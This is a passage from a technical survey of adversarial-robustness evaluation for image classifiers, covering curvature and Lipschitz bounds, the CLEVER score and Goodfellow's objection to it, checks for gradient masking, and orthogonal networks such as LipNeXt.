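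| Perturbation | Real network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One gradient step | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.7% | 85.6% |

Under PGD, the linearised network has an accuracy of 85.6% and the real one 47.7%, so the two must disagree on at least 37.9% of the perturbed images. The linear estimate of adversarial accuracy is nevertheless 48.3%, only 0.6 points above the real network's accuracy under PGD. This estimate uses the worst perturbation for the linear model, which is a single gradient step. PGD follows the gradients of the real network instead, so its perturbations are not the worst ones for the linear model.

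That estimate of 48.3% is close to the 47.7% accuracy that PGD leaves on the real network, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The single step does much less damage to the real network than the linear model predicts, while PGD finds damaging perturbations that the linear model predicts are harmless. The estimate is not a valid lower bound, because PGD reduces accuracy below it. There is also no reason to expect such close agreement on another task. Across all 45 pairs of digits, the linearised accuracy averages 53.3% under the single step and 71.9% under PGD, so the gap for 0s and 1s is wider than usual.

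Pal and Vidal assume the boundary is flat within twice the budget of each image. They call this reasonable for ReLU networks because the places where the flat pieces of the boundary meet have zero volume. But the assumption excludes every image within twice the budget of these places, and the region around them does have volume. In a network with many units, that region can contain a large share of the images, and the disagreement in the table suggests that it did here.

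### Distance bounds from the gradient and the curvature

If curvature makes the linear estimate fail, one can measure the curvature and include it in the calculation. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, describes the curvature of the loss at an image. Its largest eigenvalue, $\nu$, is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends upwards most sharply.

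Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it to bound the distance to the decision boundary from both sides. Take a two-class network and a correctly classified image with loss $\mathcal{L}$. The prediction flips when the loss reaches $\log 2$, so the adversary has to raise it by $c=\log2-\mathcal{L}$. Let $g$ be the loss gradient and $u$ the unit eigenvector that belongs to $\nu$. If the loss were exactly quadratic around the image, the $\ell_2$ length $r$ of the smallest successful perturbation would satisfy

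$$d(\|g\|)\;\le\; r\;\le\; d(|g\cdot u|),\qquad d(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is the distance over which a loss with initial slope $s$ and curvature $\nu$ rises by $c$. For the lower bound, a perturbation of length $r$ can raise the loss by at most $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$, and this has to be at least $c$. Solving for $r$ gives the left-hand side. The upper bound is the distance at which an adversary who moves along $u$ reaches the boundary. Take $\|g\|=1$, $c=1$ and $g\cdot u=0.5$, the values that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use for illustration:

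| Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Calculated from the gradient alone, the distance to the boundary is 1 in every row, but with a curvature of 12, the boundary is at most 0.37 away.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. This always happens when only one pixel can change, as in the earlier example, where the margin was $0.03-0.5t-50t^2$. The starting margin there is 0.03, the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 100. Both bounds give 0.02, the true distance, whereas the gradient alone gave 0.06.

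On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradient and $u$ averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. When $\|g\|$, $c$ and $\nu$ all equal 1, the upper bound is 6% above the lower bound at a cosine of 0.90 and 43% above it at 0.43.

Writing out the Hessian is impractical, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and its Hessian over nine million entries. Finding the largest eigenvalue requires only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors $z$, and a difference between two gradients approximates each product:

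$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(x+hz)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)}{h}.$$

Each Hessian-vector product therefore takes one extra gradient. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Ten rounds take 11 gradients per image, including the one at the image itself, which is about as much computation as a ten-step attack.

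The size of the step $h$ matters for ReLU networks because their scores are linear within each piece, so their curvature is exactly zero at almost every image. A very small $h$ would miss all the bending where pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore keep $h$ finite, and a user checking a given budget should choose a step of about the same size as that budget.

The one-gradient procedure gives a crude measure of curvature without any extra passes. In the worked example, the linear approximation predicts a mean loss of 0.568 at 4/255, and the loss after the FGSM step was 0.58. If the loss were quadratic, the excess of 0.012 would grow to about 0.047 at 8/255 and lower the bound on the accuracy ratio by about three points. This check measures curvature only along the FGSM direction, so it can miss stronger curvature in other directions.

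Neither this correction nor the two-sided formula is a guarantee. The distance $r$ is computed from a quadratic model of the loss, and the real loss can curve more sharply a little further from the image. Gradient masking can also make the measured gradient and curvature small on a network that is easy to fool. Finally, the formula uses $\ell_2$ distances, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10, so a safe $\ell_2$ radius must be divided by about 55 to get a safe $\ell_\infty$ radius.

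### Guarantees from bounded curvature

The lower bound becomes a guarantee if the measured curvature at one point is replaced by a limit on the curvature everywhere. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to compute such a limit. Let $f$ be the score of the correct class minus that of one wrong class, and suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $K$ in absolute value at any input. Then

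$$f(x+\delta)\;\ge\; f(x)-\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\|-\tfrac12K\|\delta\|^2 ,$$

and the wrong class cannot overtake the correct one within the radius

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+2Kf(x)}-\|\nabla f(x)\|}{K}.$$

This bound has the same form as the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but it holds for the real network. The limit $K$ depends only on the weights and the two classes, so we compute it once per network. For each image, we then compute one gradient per wrong class.

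Singla and Feizi compute a radius at least as large by solving an optimization problem that is convex because the curvature is limited. Their algorithm takes up to 600 gradients per image and wrong class, twelve times as many as PGD-50. When the solution lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the boundary's nearest point to the image, so the radius is the exact distance. This happened for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST test images on networks with two, three and four layers, all trained to have low curvature.

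Computing a useful $K$ is difficult. The activation functions must be smooth, such as sigmoid or softplus, because a ReLU has no second derivative at its kink. For networks of three or more layers, the formula for $K$ multiplies the largest magnifications of successive layers and squares the products, so $K$ can far exceed the true curvature of a deep network. Singla and Feizi tested fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. The table gives their certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

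| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

On the four-layer ordinary network, the mean certified radius was 0.0045, while CROWN, a verifier that uses bounds on slopes instead of curvature, certified 0.195 on average. The curvature limit therefore made the radius at least forty times smaller, so the zeros don't show that the ordinary networks were fragile. A small penalty on $K$ during training removed most of this loss and reduced clean accuracy by about one point or less.

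At the larger radius of 1.58, softplus networks trained with the penalty and adversarial examples reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% with two, three and four layers. Networks trained and certified with interval-based methods reached about 45%. Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute the certificate against only the highest-scoring wrong class. A strict lower bound on adversarial accuracy requires ruling out all nine wrong classes, so it could be lower than these figures.

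These networks are much smaller than the ones on RobustBench. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks do poorly on it. When they limited the curvature only near each image, the mean radius on an ordinary two-layer network rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but a direct extension to deeper networks brought no significant gain. Their method offers no usable certificate for an existing ReLU network with dozens of layers.

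In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) propose two lightweight ways to estimate an image's distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes its class, and they bound the error of the estimates. An error bound turns an estimate into a certificate. If an estimate can exceed the true distance by at most 20%, dividing it by 1.2 gives a safe radius. In their experiments, the estimates approximated the true distance for images close to the boundary, and their guarantees cover these images. An image can be certified at a given budget only if the region where the error bound holds extends further from the boundary than that budget.

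## Estimating a safe radius from sampled gradients

A gradient computed at an image gives no information about steeper slopes elsewhere in the ball. If we knew the steepest slope in the whole ball, it would give us a safe radius, as Hein and Andriushchenko proved. Let $m_j(x)=F_y(x)-F_j(x)$ be the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $j$. The local Lipschitz constant of this lead is its largest gradient norm within distance $R$ of the image,

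$$L_j(R)=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le R}\|\nabla m_j(x+\delta)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and no perturbation shorter than

$$r(x)=\max_{R>0}\,\min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\Big\}$$

can change the class. On a straight line away from the image, the lead over class $j$ falls by at most $L_j(R)$ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before the distance $m_j(x)/L_j(R)$. The argument covers only lines inside the ball, so the radius cannot exceed $R$. For a linear classifier the result is exact.

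In the earlier one-pixel example, the margin was $0.03-0.5t-50t^2$. The slope within distance $R$ is at most $0.5+100R$. The best choice of $R$ gives a safe radius of 0.015, while the true distance is 0.02. A larger ball can contain steeper slopes, so with $R=0.05$ the safe radius falls to 0.0055.

### Why the local constant is hard to find

The general certificate uses one constant for the whole network, which is often far too large. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep only between classes. Those steep zones determine the global constant, even for an image far from all of them. On their networks, which had one hidden layer, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global approach would give. Their formula for the local constant requires a smooth activation function, and the computation grows rapidly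 with depth because it must treat almost every path through the network separately.

In a ReLU network, the local Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest linear piece that meets the ball, and there can be too many pieces to check. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating it is hard in the worst case. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of inputs. Their exact method took an average of 69 seconds for a network with only 60 hidden units.

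### How CLEVER estimates it

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, replaces the exact constant with a statistical estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced it with the following procedure for one image and one wrong class $j$:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius $R=5$ around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the lead $m_j$ at each point and keep the largest norm.
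3. Repeat both steps until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end-point $a$, which serves as the estimate of $L_j(R)$.
5. Report the smaller of $m_j(x)/a$ and $R$ as the score.

For attacks that may aim at any class, the score is the smallest over all wrong classes.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws, after rescaling, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, which suits a gradient norm that cannot exceed $L_j(R)$. The fit is meant to extrapolate from the largest gradient norms in the sample to the largest in the ball.

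The theory doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network. The gradient norm takes only finitely many values, so with large enough batches every maximum would equal the largest value, and no limiting distribution of the required kind exists. In practice the network has so many linear pieces that the maxima look continuous, and a goodness-of-fit test accepted the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images on every network. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it can't detect a steep region too small for any sample to hit.

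Random points also explore a ball with so many dimensions poorly. An ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, so a random point in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5 typically lies only about 0.013 from the image along any one direction. The Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at average distances of 0.19 to 0.84, in directions that the samples hardly explore.

### CLEVER takes far more computation than an attack

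With these settings, CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients, or just over a million passes, for one image and one wrong class. That is more than 10,000 times as many passes as PGD-50 and about 100 times as many as AutoAttack's upper total of 9,700. On a GTX 1080 Ti, one batch of 1,024 gradients took 5.0 seconds for a ResNet-50. At that rate, the 500 batches for one image and one wrong class take 42 minutes, and scoring 1,000 images against one wrong class each takes 29 days.

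Scores changed little on most networks when the researchers used 50 or 100 batches instead of 500. But even 50 batches take about 1,000 times as much computation as PGD-50, and an ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes to check, so CLEVER can't replace an attack to save computation. It still deserves attention because it was the first score of its kind to work on large networks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) still offered it in the version that Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, and its failures also affect gradient-based methods that need less computation.

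### Results on ImageNet

The table compares average $\ell_2$ scores with the average length of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found. For these runs, the researchers used 100 ImageNet images and gave each a random target class.

| Network | Attack | CLEVER | Images whose score exceeds the attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
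| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

For every image in the last column, the estimated radius was too large, because the attack found an adversarial example inside it. With the least likely class as the target, the share of such images rose to 25% on Inception-v3 and 4% on the other two networks. The paper notes that the estimate usually exceeded the distance to the adversarial example by only a small amount. A stronger attack might reveal more errors, so these shares are minimums.

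No $\ell_\infty$ score exceeded an attack's distance on these networks, but the scores averaged only 0.001 to 0.003, while the attacks needed 0.006 to 0.031. Even a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, is larger than the average score.

On some small networks, even the average score was too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average $\ell_2$ score against the runner-up class was 0.599, more than twice the attack's 0.262.

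Jordan and Dimakis could measure the error directly because their exact method computes the true constant. They used a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1. The last column gives the error in the radius that corresponds to the average error in the constant.

| Method | Seconds | Error in constant | Effect on radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of some random gradients | 0.33 | −42% | 72% too large |
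| CLEVER | 20.6 | −37% | 59% too large |
| Exact | 69.2 | 0 | none |
| Linear relaxation, guaranteed | 0.23 | +39% | 28% too small |
| Fast-Lip, guaranteed | 0.002 | +63% | 39% too small |

CLEVER, which adds an extreme-value fit, reduced the error here by only five percentage points compared with keeping the largest random gradient, and it took about 60 times as long. Fast-Lip, which computes an upper bound on the constant instead of sampling it, took about a ten-thousandth of CLEVER's time, and it overestimated the constant, which makes the radius too small rather than too large. CLEVER also overestimated the constant on a synthetic data set, by 28%, so a user can't correct its estimates by assuming that the error always has the same sign.

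### From radii to adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy at any budget below $R$ can be estimated from the scores of individual images. The estimate is the fraction of test images that are correctly classified and whose score against every wrong class exceeds the budget. If the scores were true safe radii, this fraction would be a guaranteed lower bound on adversarial accuracy. The average score is not enough to compute it, because an average doesn't show how many images have scores above the budget.

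Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.63. The estimated adversarial accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.1 and 30% at 0.25. If the sampled constants are 37% too low, as on the handwritten digits, the correct radii are 37% smaller than the scores, and the estimates fall to 40% and 20%. An error in a score changes the estimate only if the score and the correct radius lie on opposite sides of the budget, so the estimate is least accurate when many images have radii close to the budget.

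### Goodfellow's objection

In the year that CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample takes an ordinary, fragile network and first rounds each pixel value $x$ up to the next of $c$ levels:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the staircase $h$ hardly changes what the network computes, but it is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

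The theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the probability that a sample lands on one falls towards zero, while the true constant grows. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, so each ramp must cover less than about a billionth of its step for all the samples to miss the ramps. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent ramps that narrow, but the example is still mathematically valid.

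Goodfellow also argued that no computer program meets the theorem's condition unless its output is constant, because finite precision makes every output change in jumps. Units inside a network can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a high score can come from either a robust network or a failed calculation.

### The reply, and what remains of each side

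Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for people who can inspect the network. Someone who knows the network contains a staircase function can keep it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tested this on a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet images, using two transformations that mask gradients: rounding each colour from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the transformation, so masking no longer inflated them.

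They added that CLEVER uses the scores before the network converts them into probabilities, a step where saturation is common, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions with misleading gradients. Backpropagation also computes derivatives from formulas instead of from differences between rounded outputs, which answers most of the argument about finite precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) supports them on the conversion into probabilities. It found the rounding failure that the DLR loss guards against in trained classifiers for voting data, and overcame it with a modified version of that loss. But using raw scores does not prevent saturation in units deeper in the network, which Goodfellow had also mentioned.

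The theorem no longer covers the result once the staircase's gradient is replaced. Rounding to 3 bits turns a one-level change in a pixel at the edge of a step into a 32-level change. The substitute gradient leaves out that jump, so the radius may be too large even if the sampling is perfect. This fix also requires a known layer to replace, and some networks learn to mask their gradients without one.

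The original CLEVER results contained evidence for Goodfellow's concern. One defence capped the output of each ReLU, which makes the gradient zero above the cap. On MNIST with random target classes, the cap raised the average $\ell_2$ score from 1.227 to 2.565, while the average perturbation the attack needed fell slightly, from 2.005 to 1.923. The paper presented the higher score as a sign that the network had become more resilient.

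Goodfellow's main claim, that the CLEVER score is not a lower bound, therefore stands. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lip and shares several authors with the CLEVER paper, also describes CLEVER's result as an estimate "without certificates". The reply does show that CLEVER can give reasonable estimates when a user knows how a network masks its gradients and can work around the masking. There are also guaranteed alternatives for large networks. Avant and Morgansen's *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) computes upper bounds on local constants for the ImageNet networks AlexNet and VGG-16.

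### Cheap checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking also makes the one-gradient bounds less reliable. It weakens FGSM, so the upper bound becomes loose. If masking makes the gradients vanish, the predicted rise in loss is too small and the lower bound is too high. If it instead makes the loss rise sharply near the image and then fall again, the gradient is large and the lower bound may be very low.

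The simplest check for gradient masking is to count images whose gradient is exactly zero, which takes no extra computation. Another is to repeat the FGSM step with random signs and compare the accuracies. If random signs lower accuracy as much as the gradient's signs do, the gradient contains no useful information. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this idea to a defence that compresses images and found that attacks did about as well with random noise as with the real gradient, which suggested masking.

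Another check compares the gradient with the measured change in loss over a short step. *DRIFT* (2025) did this on an ImageNet network along ten random directions per image and reported mismatches of mostly 0.001 to 0.01. But because the input has so many dimensions, a gradient of the reported median length, 1.67, gives a slope of only about 0.004 along a typical random direction. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are as large as the slopes. Stepping along the gradient is a clearer test, because the slope there should equal the gradient's full length. Even a correct gradient may poorly predict how the loss behaves elsewhere in the ball.

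*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested whether the gradient remains reliable by computing the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and that of a ten-step PGD attack. This comparison takes about 11 gradients per image. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network or training method | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
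|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| FGSM examples, budget 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| PGD examples, budget 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Carmon2019Unlabeled | 66.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 0.68 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |

The similarity was below 0.5 for the two published defences that Gomes suspected of masking, and 0.65 to 0.77 for the other nine. Comparing FGSM with PGD accuracy would have missed both defences, since the gaps are only 4.0 and 2.5 points. The five-step check that Bai and colleagues recommend might miss them for the same reason. A low similarity doesn't distinguish masking from plain fragility, as the first row shows, but the one-gradient bounds are unreliable in either case. Gomes warns that the values depend on the architecture, so they need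 to be compared with values from a trustworthy network of the same type. His accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that he used only about 200 images.

### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtler problem with feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. An attack on the margin tries to lower the correct class's score and raise the best wrong score at once. If these two goals require changing a pixel in opposite directions, the attack follows whichever has the larger gradient, even when the other would succeed. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and can move by at most 2. The combined gradient moves it to +2, where the prediction is still correct, although moving it to −2 would change the prediction.

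Ma and colleagues applied five standard tests for masking to four defences with this problem. The tests look for these signs:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- A larger budget does not help the attack.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one that uses them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.

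None of the tests flagged any of the four defences, although PGD had overstated their adversarial accuracy by 25 to 37 points compared with AutoAttack. A test's outcome can also depend on its settings. In Gomes's runs, adversarial interpolation kept 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, which counts as a warning sign, but Ma and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero.

Computing the gradient imbalance ratio takes one forward and two backward passes per image. Among the pixels where the two aims conflict, the net gradient is summed separately for those that each aim dominates, and the larger sum is divided by the smaller. The ratio was high for the affected defences, but it does not measure how much PGD overstates their accuracy. A defence called MART had a higher ratio than one called Sense, yet PGD overstated MART's accuracy by about 5 points and Sense's by 26.

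A more direct test is to run 20 steps of PGD on the best wrong score alone. On all four defences, this fooled the network more often than attacking the whole margin did. The training method can also be a warning sign. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes some probability, left an otherwise undefended network with 10.86% accuracy under PGD, although its true adversarial accuracy was zero.

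Passing a set of checks is weak evidence if the checks are easy to pass. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) required four checks before any claim of robustness, and all 50 of its test cases passed. But it checked one image per case, and one of the checks was that the attack's loss never falls as the budget grows. The reported curve passed this check automatically because it carried the best perturbation from each budget over to the next. Without that step, only 35 of 40 distinct cases passed it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, found that no single procedure yet detects masking in every type of system.

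A more demanding test checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) replaces the network's last layer with a two-class one, trained so that the ball around an image is certain to contain such an example. An attack that misses the example is too weak for that network. The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and stronger attacks then broke the other two.

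Running AutoAttack on a small random sample is simpler. With 50 images and a true value near 40%, the standard error is about 7 points, small enough to reveal a 30-point overestimate like those above. This takes at most 485,000 passes, about half as many as PGD-50 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. AutoAttack also works well when gradients are imbalanced. An ensemble that Ma and colleagues designed for this problem lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack on the defences they tested.

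## Guaranteed lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

CLEVER cannot guarantee a radius because its samples may miss the steepest slope in the ball. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, computed from the network's weights, holds for every input. We compute it once per network, and each image then takes a single forward pass.

A correct prediction with margin $M$ withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$, as proved in the first section. If the correct class scores 3.0 and the runner-up 1.2, the margin is 1.8. The safe radius is then $1.8/\sqrt2\approx1.27$ if $L=1$, but only 0.00127 if the best available bound on $L$ is 1,000. Changing one pixel value by a single level out of 255 is a perturbation of length 0.0039, which the smaller radius doesn't cover.

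Certified accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images whose margin exceeds $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. Computing it for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 10,000 passes, compared with 30,000 for the full one-gradient procedure and a million for PGD-50. The same 10,000 passes give the certified accuracy at every budget.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so certificates use a bound that we can assemble layer by layer. If one layer magnifies a change by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together magnify it by at most $L_1L_2$. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the largest magnification in the $\ell_2$ norm is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the matrix's largest singular value. A ReLU never moves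 two values further apart, so its constant is 1. For a plain stack of $K$ such layers,

$$L\;\le\;\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

Convolutions are linear, so the rule covers them too.

A small refinement treats each pair of classes separately. The lead of class $y$ over class $j$ depends on the last layer only through the difference between rows $y$ and $j$ of its matrix. Replacing that layer's spectral norm with the length of this difference gives a Lipschitz constant $L_j$ for the lead, and the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds $L_j\varepsilon$ for every $j \ne y$. This bound is never worse than the formula with $\sqrt2$, because the length of the difference is at most $\sqrt2$ times the last layer's spectral norm.

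The usual way to compute a spectral norm is to run power iteration, the method described earlier for the Hessian, on $W^\top W$. For the current vector $v$, the estimate $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ is a magnification the matrix really achieves, so it approaches the norm from below. Stopping early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. To avoid this, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from $W_{(0)}=W$ and multiplies the matrix by its own transpose $n$ times:

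$$W_{(i+1)}=W_{(i)}^\top W_{(i)},\qquad \|W\|\le\big\|W_{(n)}\big\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Take a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, and start power iteration from a vector with equal entries:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
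| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

For a matrix of rank $r$, $n$ rounds of Gram iteration overestimate the norm by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. For a layer with 128 units, the overestimate is at most 7.9% after five rounds and 0.12% after eleven.

### Why the product fails on ordinary networks

The product of the layers' norms is the Lipschitz constant the network would have if every layer magnified most in the direction that the layer before it magnified most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is over a million. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such mismatches or to keep the individual norms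 small.

Even an exact value of $L$ would not give useful certificates for most ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The average slope on that path is about 146, so the true constant is at least 103. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a much smaller margin on the same image, about 0.34, but a certified radius of 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the constant is known. A useful certificate needs a network trained so that its constant is small and the layer product doesn't badly overstate it.

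Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token, or piece of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. Take three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and let token $i$ give token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{x_ix_j}$. As the first token changes from $0$, its output initially changes at the rate $(1+2t^2)/3$, which grows without limit as $t$ grows. Pixel values have a limited range, so the slope over valid images is finite, but bounding it requires tracking how large the tokens can become in every layer. Some researchers have replaced the product of tokens with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite constant that grows with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional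 networks.

### Building a network with a constant of 1

An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W=I$, preserves the length of every vector. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' norms because no layer magnifies one direction more than another. Activations can still make the product bound loose. ReLU discards changes in negative inputs, so many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values in each pair and preserves lengths almost everywhere.

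The remaining difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. The oldest method adds a penalty proportional to $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and a valid certificate has to use their measured norms instead of 1. Most later methods compute $W$ from unconstrained parameters with a formula that can only produce an orthogonal matrix. For example, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

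$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ has fewer columns than rows. The matrix $P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ is a projection, so $P^2=P$ and $W^\top W=I-4P+4P^2=I$. If $V$ has a single column, $W$ is a reflection in a mirror. Training can change $V$ freely without ever breaking the constraint.

Other formulas depend on numerical approximations that can be inaccurate. Among popular orthogonal layers, SOC uses a truncated series and LOT uses Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that from a common random initialization, LOT's matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 Newton steps, and they cite earlier work showing that SOC layers can have a constant above 1. A certificate that assumes a constant of 1 is too large if the true constant is higher.

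A small Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins are large, since a network whose scores hardly vary also has a small constant. A network with a constant of 1 cannot reduce its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores, as an ordinary network can, so its training loss has to reward margin directly. One common method subtracts an offset, typically $\sqrt2\varepsilon$, from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds every other score by more than the offset. Lai and colleagues add a factor that reduces the loss on images with large margins, so that training concentrates on the remaining images. On a small CIFAR-10 network, their loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% compared with cross-entropy, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

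### LipNeXt

Networks of this kind long stayed small because the formulas that keep convolutions orthogonal take a lot of computation and larger versions gained little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters by removing both the formulas and the convolutions.

Their optimizer updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies a matrix by a rotation, which is the matrix exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. The truncation errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data (epoch).

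LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels of the image by one position up, down, left or right, which lets neighbouring positions mix. A shift that wraps around at the edges only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that no other single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves length, except for the same shifts with the sign flipped. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

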